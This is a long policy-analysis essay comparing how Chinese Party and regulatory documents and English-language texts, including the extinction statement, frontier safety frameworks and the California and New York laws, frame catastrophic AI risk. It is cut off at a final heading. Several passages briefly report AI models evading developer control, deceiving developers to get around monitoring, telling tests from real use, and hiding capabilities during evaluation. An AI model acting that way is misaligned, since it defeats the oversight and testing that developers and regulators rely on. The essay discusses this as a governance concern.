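# How Chinese policy documents frame AI risk, compared with catastrophic-risk framings in English

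## What is being compared, and how to read a Chinese policy document

In China, the most important texts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence come from the Communist Party, ministries and standards committees. They often place AI among the hazards that public safety officials already handle, such as industrial accidents, epidemics and cyber incidents. Texts in English come from a looser mix of research groups, AI developers, legislatures and government agencies, and many start from catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties, or from human extinction. Do the Chinese and English texts express different concerns, or the same concerns in different terms?

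Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before China published its main texts on AI emergencies and on loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). More fundamentally, two texts can name the same risk but treat it as a different kind of problem, so counting shared risks is not enough to compare them. Suppose a chatbot helps an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. A health official may see a biosafety incident, which calls for disease surveillance and hospital capacity. An AI researcher may see a model with a dangerous capability, which its developer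 should have tested for before release. Both fear the outbreak, but they disagree about who should have prevented it and when.

Communication scholars call this choice framing. In Robert Entman's definition, reproduced in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, writers frame something when they select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text. This promotes a particular definition of the problem, along with a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In AI policy, the frame usually also indicates which institution has to act.

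### Two readings of the Chinese record

On the public-safety reading, Chinese documents treat AI mainly as one more hazard for existing safety institutions. The main evidence comes from Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. In July 2024, Party leaders called for oversight of AI safety in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Sheehan inferred that they had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, akin to industrial disasters or disease outbreaks. He did not think this ruled out more extreme fears, and he also argued that concern about catastrophic AI risk was gaining ground in China's top policy circles.

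On the catastrophic-risk reading, the documents show real official concern about mass harm or loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) defends this reading. It points out that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and concludes from this that the authorities are "seriously considering" AI catastrophes as destructive as a major natural disaster. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, similarly concludes that the Chinese authorities regard the escape of advanced AI from human oversight as serious enough to plan for.

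Sheehan and Zhang's group rely on the same kind of evidence: which hazards are listed next to AI. Listing AI beside earthquakes may mean that officials expect it to cause harm on that scale, or only that they have made the people who deal with earthquakes responsible for AI too. Chinese law sorts emergency incidents into four categories (natural disasters, accident disasters, public health incidents and social security incidents), and each includes both small and very large events. An official text that described how AI could cause mass harm and required someone to test for it would be much stronger evidence.

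A few writers would reject both readings. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) ties Chinese AI policy to national development plans, while Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that political control comes first.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which is protection against accidents, and "security", which is protection against threats. For years Party leaders have called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. An English reader will take "safe" to mean that a system does not malfunction and obeys its operators, but "secure" to mean that no foreign power can sabotage it or cut it off. Sheehan judged from the context that older uses of the phrase concerned national security and sovereign control over AI. Yet the English version of Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks that Zhang and colleagues quote translates it as "safety,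 reliability and controllability", which an AI safety researcher could easily read as a statement about keeping machines under human command.

Official translations use both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, sometimes within one sentence. The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), published in Chinese and English, describes China's approach as centered on "the people's safety" and grounded in "political security", where the Chinese uses *anquan* both times. In one heading, a single *anquan* becomes "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security".

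Outside translators also have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices are open to argument. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, gave its draft standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) an English title with the word "security". Translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, changed it to "safety" because they thought the draft was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. But many of the draft's 31 risks have little to do with accidents. In the finished national standard, as the China Media Project points out, violations of "core socialist values" head the list. CSET later wrote in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that the standards reflect leaders' worries about output that the Party finds objectionable. Neither "safety" nor "security" would lead a foreign reader to expect such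 a standard to cover a chatbot's criticism of the Party, which is not an accident in the ordinary English sense.

The name of a whole policy field has the same problem. Official English versions translate *gonggong anquan zhili* (公共安全治理) as "public security governance", which suggests policing. "Public safety governance" is a closer translation, because the field covers emergencies, work safety, food and drug safety, biosafety and, since 2024, AI.

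### Two background doctrines

Xi proposed the "comprehensive national security concept" in April 2014. It extends national security to about twenty domains, including food, finance, nuclear power, biology and AI. The 2025 white paper ranks political security, which chiefly means the Party's hold on power, ahead of the rest. When a document places AI under national security, readers can therefore infer that the leadership considers AI important, but they learn little about which harm the leadership has in mind.

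"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) means planning for the worst case and fixing a minimum that officials must defend. In May 2023, Xi told his national security officials to adopt "bottom-line thinking and worst-case-scenario thinking" about threats to the country in general, CNN (2023) reported. Officials have also used the phrase for much smaller matters. The survey *baseline thinking* includes uses about poverty relief, COVID-19 and a local Party secretary's response to an explosion at a chemical factory in Hubei. When the phrase appears next to AI, it is a request for contingency plans and does not prove that anyone is thinking of extinction.

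### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, and Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance. TC260, the committee behind the draft standard with the disputed title, writes technical standards under the CAC's guidance. CNCERT, the national emergency response center for computer networks, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260. The Ministry of Emergency Management, founded in 2018, handles natural disasters, fires and industrial accidents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state-backed think tank that studies telecommunications and AI.

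### What each kind of document can prove

Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in authority, so a quotation means little unless the reader knows who issued the document. The table lists the types of document from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of document | Issuer | Force | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and five-year plans | Party Central Committee; the legislature approves the final plan | Directs the whole state | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
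| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 |
| Departmental rules | CAC and other ministries | Binding | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Standards and guides | TC260 and similar committees | Mostly voluntary | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT and other institutes | None | CAICT report on code-generating models, November 2025 |
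| Delegates' and experts' statements | Individuals | None | Scientists' joint statements on AI risk |

The more authoritative a Chinese policy document is, the less detail it tends to give. Ng (2024), an analyst at the Beijing group Concordia AI, ranks Party plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of leadership thinking in the talk *AI Policy in China*. A clause in one of these documents proves that the leaders agreed on a priority and expect ministries to act, but it is usually too short to show what danger they had in mind. Speeches by top leaders have similar authority and a similar lack of detail. White papers are longer, but officials write them partly for foreigners. According to Xinhua's *China releases white paper on national security* (2025), one aim of that white paper was to improve international understanding of China's security work. White papers are good evidence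 of the official line but weaker evidence of how officials privately rank their worries.

A law shows what the state is prepared to impose. The amended Cybersecurity Law has new language on AI risk monitoring and assessment, but China has no general AI law. Two groups of scholars have drafted proposals for one, with provisions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. These drafts carry only the scholars' own authority, though English-language readers sometimes mistake them for bills before the legislature. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times.

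Departmental rules are the best guide to what regulators check. The CAC's Interim Measures of 2023 require many providers of generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The criteria include core socialist values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues, who favor the catastrophic-risk reading, concede that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, though the measures might later be extended to cover catastrophe. The signatures on a rule can also show which agencies have influence. The economic planning commission signed the Interim Measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) take this as a sign of the commission's growing influence over AI.

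Standards and guides contain the most explicit language about extreme risks, but they are also the easiest documents to read too much into. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document advising providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. Three months later it released the first draft of a more authoritative national standard on the same subject, which, as Ng observed, omitted the long-term risks. If a risk appears in a TC260 guide, specialists close to the regulator thought it worth including, but that doesn't mean anyone has to test for it. CSET doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow even the published standards on content.

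However, a "voluntary" standard can be harder to ignore than the word suggests. TC260's 2023 draft directed providers to assess themselves against all its requirements before filing a service with the regulator. A company that wants to launch a chatbot legally has little choice about following such a standard, so a sentence in it matters more than the same sentence in a general framework.

Think-tank reports show which options officials are likely to hear about. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, describes a common pattern in which experts close to the state study a new technology, identify its benefits and risks, and then recommend what regulators should do. These recommendations may or may not become policy.

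Statements by individuals carry even less weight. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks articles signed by individual scholars or Party members below committee-approved commentary. But Sheehan argues that China's senior scientists often have more say in policy than their American peers, because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Their statements may be early signs of where policy is going.

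When Chinese delegates endorse a statement abroad, their motive is hard to judge. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but Sheehan declined to treat the signature as proof that Beijing believed the declaration, since it imposed no new duties and Beijing also wanted to be included in the discussions. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their comparison to capture what each government tells its own public.

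A signed article by a senior official falls between these ranks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. He began with political security and the danger that fabricated video might set off unrest, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an analysis from an American policy group. The essay is strong evidence of the security ministry's concerns, but it does not bind the CAC or anyone else.

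Sometimes a phrase from a lower-level document later appears in leaders' statements, which is better evidence of the leadership's position than any single text. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain always under human control. Sheehan thought little could be concluded from this because it was soft law from one ministry. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023, and Xi made it again in Shanghai in July 2026. By then it was plainly the leadership's position, though SCSP fairly asks "whose control?" Both a Party that wants to control information and a researcher who fears runaway AI could endorse the demand.

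### Neither side is uniform

"Anglophone" here means writing in English, much of it by people outside English-speaking countries. The Zhang paper has six authors, four of whom work at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The views of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan belong to both literatures. Yao is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue is a leading Chinese scholar of technology policy. In 2023 they joined Western scientists in writing an English-language paper that warned of human extinction.

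Chinese experts also disagree. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao Wen, who heads a major AI laboratory, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued that research urgently needed to shift toward safety. According to SCSP, the security ministry and the CAC favor control, while the economic planning and industry ministries favor rapid adoption. SCSP also finds a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, which has far less institutional power than either group.

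The English-language side is just as divided. Some policy writers think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. The American government has at times rejected the vocabulary itself. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

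## English-language framings, from the extinction statement to California's law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* in 2002, well before today's AI systems existed. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically" reduce its potential. Permanence matters more in this definition than the number of deaths. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

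Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk is one that threatens such destruction. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the definition, quotes his explanation that by "humanity" he did not mean to exclude animals, the environment or humanity's successors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, since a species that dies out also loses its potential.

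Both definitions cover more than extinction. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves the survivors at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She also finds "potential" hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could destroy it. Even a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would leave that future possible. She prefers to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by a large fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would.

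The same arithmetic supports giving such risks priority. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, the same as eighty accidents with a hundred deaths each. The expected loss is far larger if it includes the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries. Greaves concludes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly be worth more than almost anything else. An unrecoverable loss also rules out the usual way of improving safety, which is to study one accident in order to prevent the next.

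The step about future people is open to dispute. Greaves explains that it follows naturally if the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on theories in which only effects on particular people matter, or in which relieving suffering matters far more than creating happiness. People who hold those theories may still dread a permanent dictatorship. Some estimates of the risk are also so high that the argument hardly needs to count future people. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction within a century unless people act. Ord regards AI that does not share human goals as the largest single source of that risk.

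### Two objections

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call numbers like one in six speculation disguised as measurement. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Governments also have to choose among threats, and they spend little effort on some other threats that nobody can rule out, such as an alien invasion.

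Defenders of forecasting reply that leaders have to act on unique events anyway, and that a rough number at least makes their judgment visible. Greaves cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy had no frequency to base this on, but his estimate was still meaningful. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The objection to forecasting is strong against anyone who ranks policies by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous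 loss. It is weaker against precautions that would make sense across a wide range of probabilities, as most of the policies that later came out of this tradition would.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument, including the claim that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did bring in money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms, and companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

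In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people exposed to narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, notes that it tested individuals and leaves open how such narratives affect research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Crowding out would do the most damage in those areas. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

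Experts do not divide neatly into two camps, and their top concerns mix harms already under way with ones that have yet to happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to choose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Centralization of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities followed, each with between 21% and 24%.

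### The statement of 2023

The best-known English-language text on catastrophic AI risk is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in May 2023. It calls on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

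The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone, and it doesn't assign anyone the task of reducing the risk. The Center's short preamble explains that the statement is brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center wanted those who shared the concern to know how many others did. People with different theories could easily sign such a text, so the signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than their number suggests.

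The extinction statement uses the word "other" to group extinction from AI with "societal-scale" risks, most of which would not end humanity. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and even a nuclear war might leave survivors. The signatories therefore asked for the priority that governments already give, or should give, to pandemics and nuclear war, rather than for a new category of emergency.

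The two comparisons also suggest different remedies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, used nuclear weapons to argue for international cooperation, since countries had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks. He used COVID-19 to argue for preparation, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before it and that governments should set up institutions early "so that AI risks don't catch us off guard". A Chinese emergency official could have made the second argument, so listing AI next to epidemics is not peculiar to China.

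Some signatories worked in China, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. They signed only as individuals, but they accepted the comparison.

Hendrycks and his colleagues also tried to answer the charge of distraction in advance. The press release calls it "crucial" to deal with harms people already feel. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the following week, they argued that some remedies work for both kinds of harm. Legal liability for developers, which the AI Now Institute had proposed with present harms in mind, would cover copyright infringement and also help with chemical weapons. The newsletter also records how quickly the language had reached governments. A few months earlier the White House press secretary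 had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, but by then a federal research plan was calling for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities. Vance's later dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" shows that this official interest did not last.

### From a warning to a threshold

AI developers cannot test a model for "extinction", so they turned the general warning into tests of whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, breaks into computer networks or hides its behavior from the people who supervise it. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will find and manage catastrophic risks.

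The core of a good framework is a pair of thresholds joined by an "if-then" rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how it should work. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets one threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and another for a measure of its safeguards, such as how reliably its filters stop dangerous requests. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second. If they cannot, the company pauses development or release until they do.

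Companies have acted on this kind of reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This procedure depends much less on the guessed probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize, because developers could decide to add safeguards without predicting an outbreak or estimating its death toll.

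Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore has causes other than a lack of technical knowledge.

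The low scores have fairly concrete causes. Industrial safety depends on stating how much risk is acceptable, but every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Seven of the twelve received no credit for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. On loss of control, the criteria called for safeguards, but companies mostly described open research questions. The study graded written commitments, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests.

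The grading shows how much of this tradition's idea of good practice comes from ordinary industrial safety, though the evaluators borrow from it more than the companies do. The evaluators also explain the limits of this approach. Airlines and power stations became safer by learning from accidents over decades. Stelling's group doubts that AI developers can rely on this, because some harms may be irreversible and a model's abilities may grow faster than its safeguards. Unlike industrial equipment, an advanced system might also conceal what it can do during a test. These differences are the main reason why people who take their methods from industry still ask for testing before release.

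### Catastrophe as a legal term

In September 2025 California made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, frontier AI governance had until then rested largely on voluntary commitments. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings estimates that this covers five to eight companies.

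The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as it stands in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), has numbers where the 2023 statement had none. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

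- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold of fifty casualties is closer to the scale of a bad train crash than to human extinction. Chinese rules also grade accidents by deaths and money lost. The Californian definition differs from an ordinary accident grade because it lists the ways the harm must come about. A data center fire that killed sixty people would meet the number but would not count. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so if a chatbot harmed many users in separate conversations over a year, the total would not make it a catastrophe under this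 law. Legislators also excluded information that people can easily find elsewhere, because they wanted to capture the danger that the model adds.

California's law links AI risk to emergency management. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

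The threshold for reporting an incident is lower than the threshold for a catastrophe. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes a death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A state emergency office is now responsible for receiving reports of such deception, an arrangement that combines the public-safety and catastrophic-risk framings.

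One weakness of the law is that it lets each company define the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, so a company with a vague framework takes on vague duties. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that what would violate a framework remains unclear. Even so, trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

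New York began with a different definition and later adopted California's. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. The central term in that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators revise it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in. She signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general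 business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as first passed | New York, RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion in property damage | At least $1 billion in damage to money or property rights | More than $1 billion in property damage |
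| Routes to harm | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Creation or use of such weapons; unsupervised crime | Same as California |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

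Critics called the amended act weaker, and in one important respect it is. The first version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the amended requirements concern frameworks, disclosure and reporting. But the amendments also widened the definition of catastrophe. They halved the casualty threshold and made evading control a separate route to harm, when previously it was only something that a developer's tests had to cover.

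New York's legislators first assigned incident reports to the state's emergency services and then to a financial regulator, though the kinds of disaster they had in mind hardly changed. California defines these disasters in nearly the same way and sends its reports to an emergency office. The choice of agency may reflect bargaining or spare capacity as much as anyone's theory of the danger. The same may be true in China, so the ministry its leaders put in charge is an uncertain guide to what they fear.

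### Sorting risks by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a common reference on the subject. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among its senior advisers. The panel gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, so China's participation does not mean that it agrees with the contents.

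Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises. "Malicious use" covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. "Malfunctions" covers unreliable systems and loss of control. "Systemic risks" covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Extinction is not a category. They group loss of control with ordinary mistakes, as two ways a product can fail to do what people want. This classification would be familiar to engineers and to officials who handle industrial accidents.

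However, the report distinguishes loss of control from other defects. Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, some of which are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Manufacturers can normally assume that a faulty product will behave the same way in the laboratory as in a customer's home, but developers of frontier models can no longer count on this.

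The report's scope is relevant to the complaint about distraction. The previous edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition drops these to concentrate on emerging risks, and refers readers to a United Nations scientific panel for the broader concerns. The motive was reasonable, since a narrower report can go deeper and another body was taking up the rest. But an influential institution still narrowed its agenda in a way that left out several present harms, an effect that the experiment on individual readers could not detect.

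The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, to mean a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale, but the definition doesn't specify a number of deaths. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework of the kind that companies had first written voluntarily. The list of threatened interests would fit into a Chinese document on public safety governance. But European legislators tied the risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", so the first duty to act falls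 on the company that built the model.

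## Party decisions and plans: the 2024 Third Plenum, the 2025 Politburo session and the 2026 Five-Year Plan

California's legislators defined an AI catastrophe by its casualties, cost and possible causes, but none of the Chinese Communist Party's main texts contains such a definition. The leadership's statements on AI risk from July 2024, April 2025 and March 2026 are short and general, so readers have to infer what the leaders fear from where the statements appear in the texts and how officials later explained them.

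### Half a sentence in the Third Plenum decision

The Party's Central Committee holds several full meetings, or plenums, in each five-year term, and the third usually deals with economic reform. The one in July 2024 produced a decision of 50 pages with 300 reform measures for completion by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Half a sentence calls for oversight of AI safety. It comes at the end of item 51, on public safety governance, in the part of the decision about national security. In the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), item 51 goes through the hazards in this order:

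1. Major public emergencies: better command, stronger local capacity, and disaster prevention and relief.
2. Work safety: finding and dealing with hazards, and investigating afterwards who was liable.
3. Food and drugs: a better system of responsibility.
4. Biosafety: monitoring, early warning, prevention and control.
5. Cybersecurity: a stronger system.
6. AI: "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

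For the first five, the Party promised to improve, refine or strengthen existing arrangements. AI was the only one for which it promised to "institute" a new system. China already had three sets of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, which dealt mainly with online content, so leaders concerned only with content would have had little reason to ask for a new system. The decision also covered generative AI in a separate section. Sheehan therefore said "with confidence" that AI safety in item 51 does not refer to worries about what chatbots write.

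The next item, 52, also suggests that leaders did not see AI chiefly as a cause of unrest. It covers public complaints, organized crime and the Party's work in neighborhoods, all a usual part of keeping order, and leaders could have put AI there if they had seen it that way.

The list is much weaker evidence of how much harm the leaders expected, since food safety and biosafety, like the legal categories of emergency, include small events as well as very large ones. The items aren't ranked by severity either, because major disasters come first. AI is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, but the drafters may have put them together simply because the CAC regulates both.

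In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) interviewed Sheehan two months after the plenum, and Sheehan went further than in his own article. He said that the decision and some later explanations tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety. He also said that the concept of AI safety in these policy documents concerned AI escaping human control, or very large catastrophes from the most powerful models, and did not include deepfakes. The first claim fits item 51 well, but the second needs other support because item 51 does not refer to powerful models or human control.

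### How officials explained it

The Party published a study guide to help officials understand the decision. Two publishing houses compiled it, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its organization department, which manages the careers of officials. The guide has less authority than the decision itself, but it is good evidence of what the Party wanted its members to think the decision meant. Question 97 in CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a partial translation, asks why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. (In the answer, the translators render the same Chinese phrase as "AI security".)

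The compilers gave three reasons. The first is the speed of AI's development. They warned that AI may change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, affecting economic security and social stability. The second is economic. They wrote that China should learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", a phrase that recalls the Chinese saying about polluting first and cleaning up afterwards. In their view, officials should assess the "unpredictable security risks" of a disruptive technology and stop pursuing crude growth "at the expense of safety". The third is China's role in global governance. The compilers wrote that AI is "tied to the destiny of all mankind" and that the Americans, the Europeans and the British were already setting standards, making rules and holding summits.

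The guide's answer presents AI as one part of the comprehensive national security concept. This is an odd explanation for a clause that comes from a paragraph on public safety, where it appears alongside disasters and epidemics. The answer does not mention accidents, outbreaks or AI systems escaping their operators, and it does not compare AI with work safety or biosafety.

The guide's phrase about the destiny of mankind and its use of "unpredictable" might still support the catastrophic-risk reading. The phrase introduces an argument for Chinese leadership in making international rules, and Chinese diplomats use similar language about many subjects, so it is weaker evidence than "unpredictable". By including that word, the guide tells officials to prepare for dangers that nobody has yet identified, so its list of harms was evidently not meant to be complete.

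An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, was more explicit. Sheehan reports that it pointed to the potential safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose models controllable. These terms are close to those used in English-language safety research. The article's publication there shows that the idea was acceptable at a high level, but not what the Central Committee meant.

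Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, also discussed the decision in an August 2024 interview with the state news agency. In the Chinese text, which the *China Securities Journal* (2024) carried in abridged form, the interviewer asked him about the passage on developing and managing generative AI, though English summaries can give the impression that he was explaining the safety clause in item 51. His answer therefore shows how the lead regulator saw its existing job and is less informative about the new oversight system.

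That job was mostly about ordinary misuse. Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024) reports that the risks Zhuang named were breaches of personal data, false information and violations of intellectual property. He also promised to simplify model registration and lower companies' costs. The Chinese text has a heading about holding the "bottom line" of safety, and what follows is largely about these same risks. But Zhuang also said that China would develop standards for grading risks, safety testing and emergency response. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, highlighted the testing and emergency response standards in its summary. A regulator could apply such standards to data leaks or to much more serious harms.

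### Xi Jinping at the Politburo

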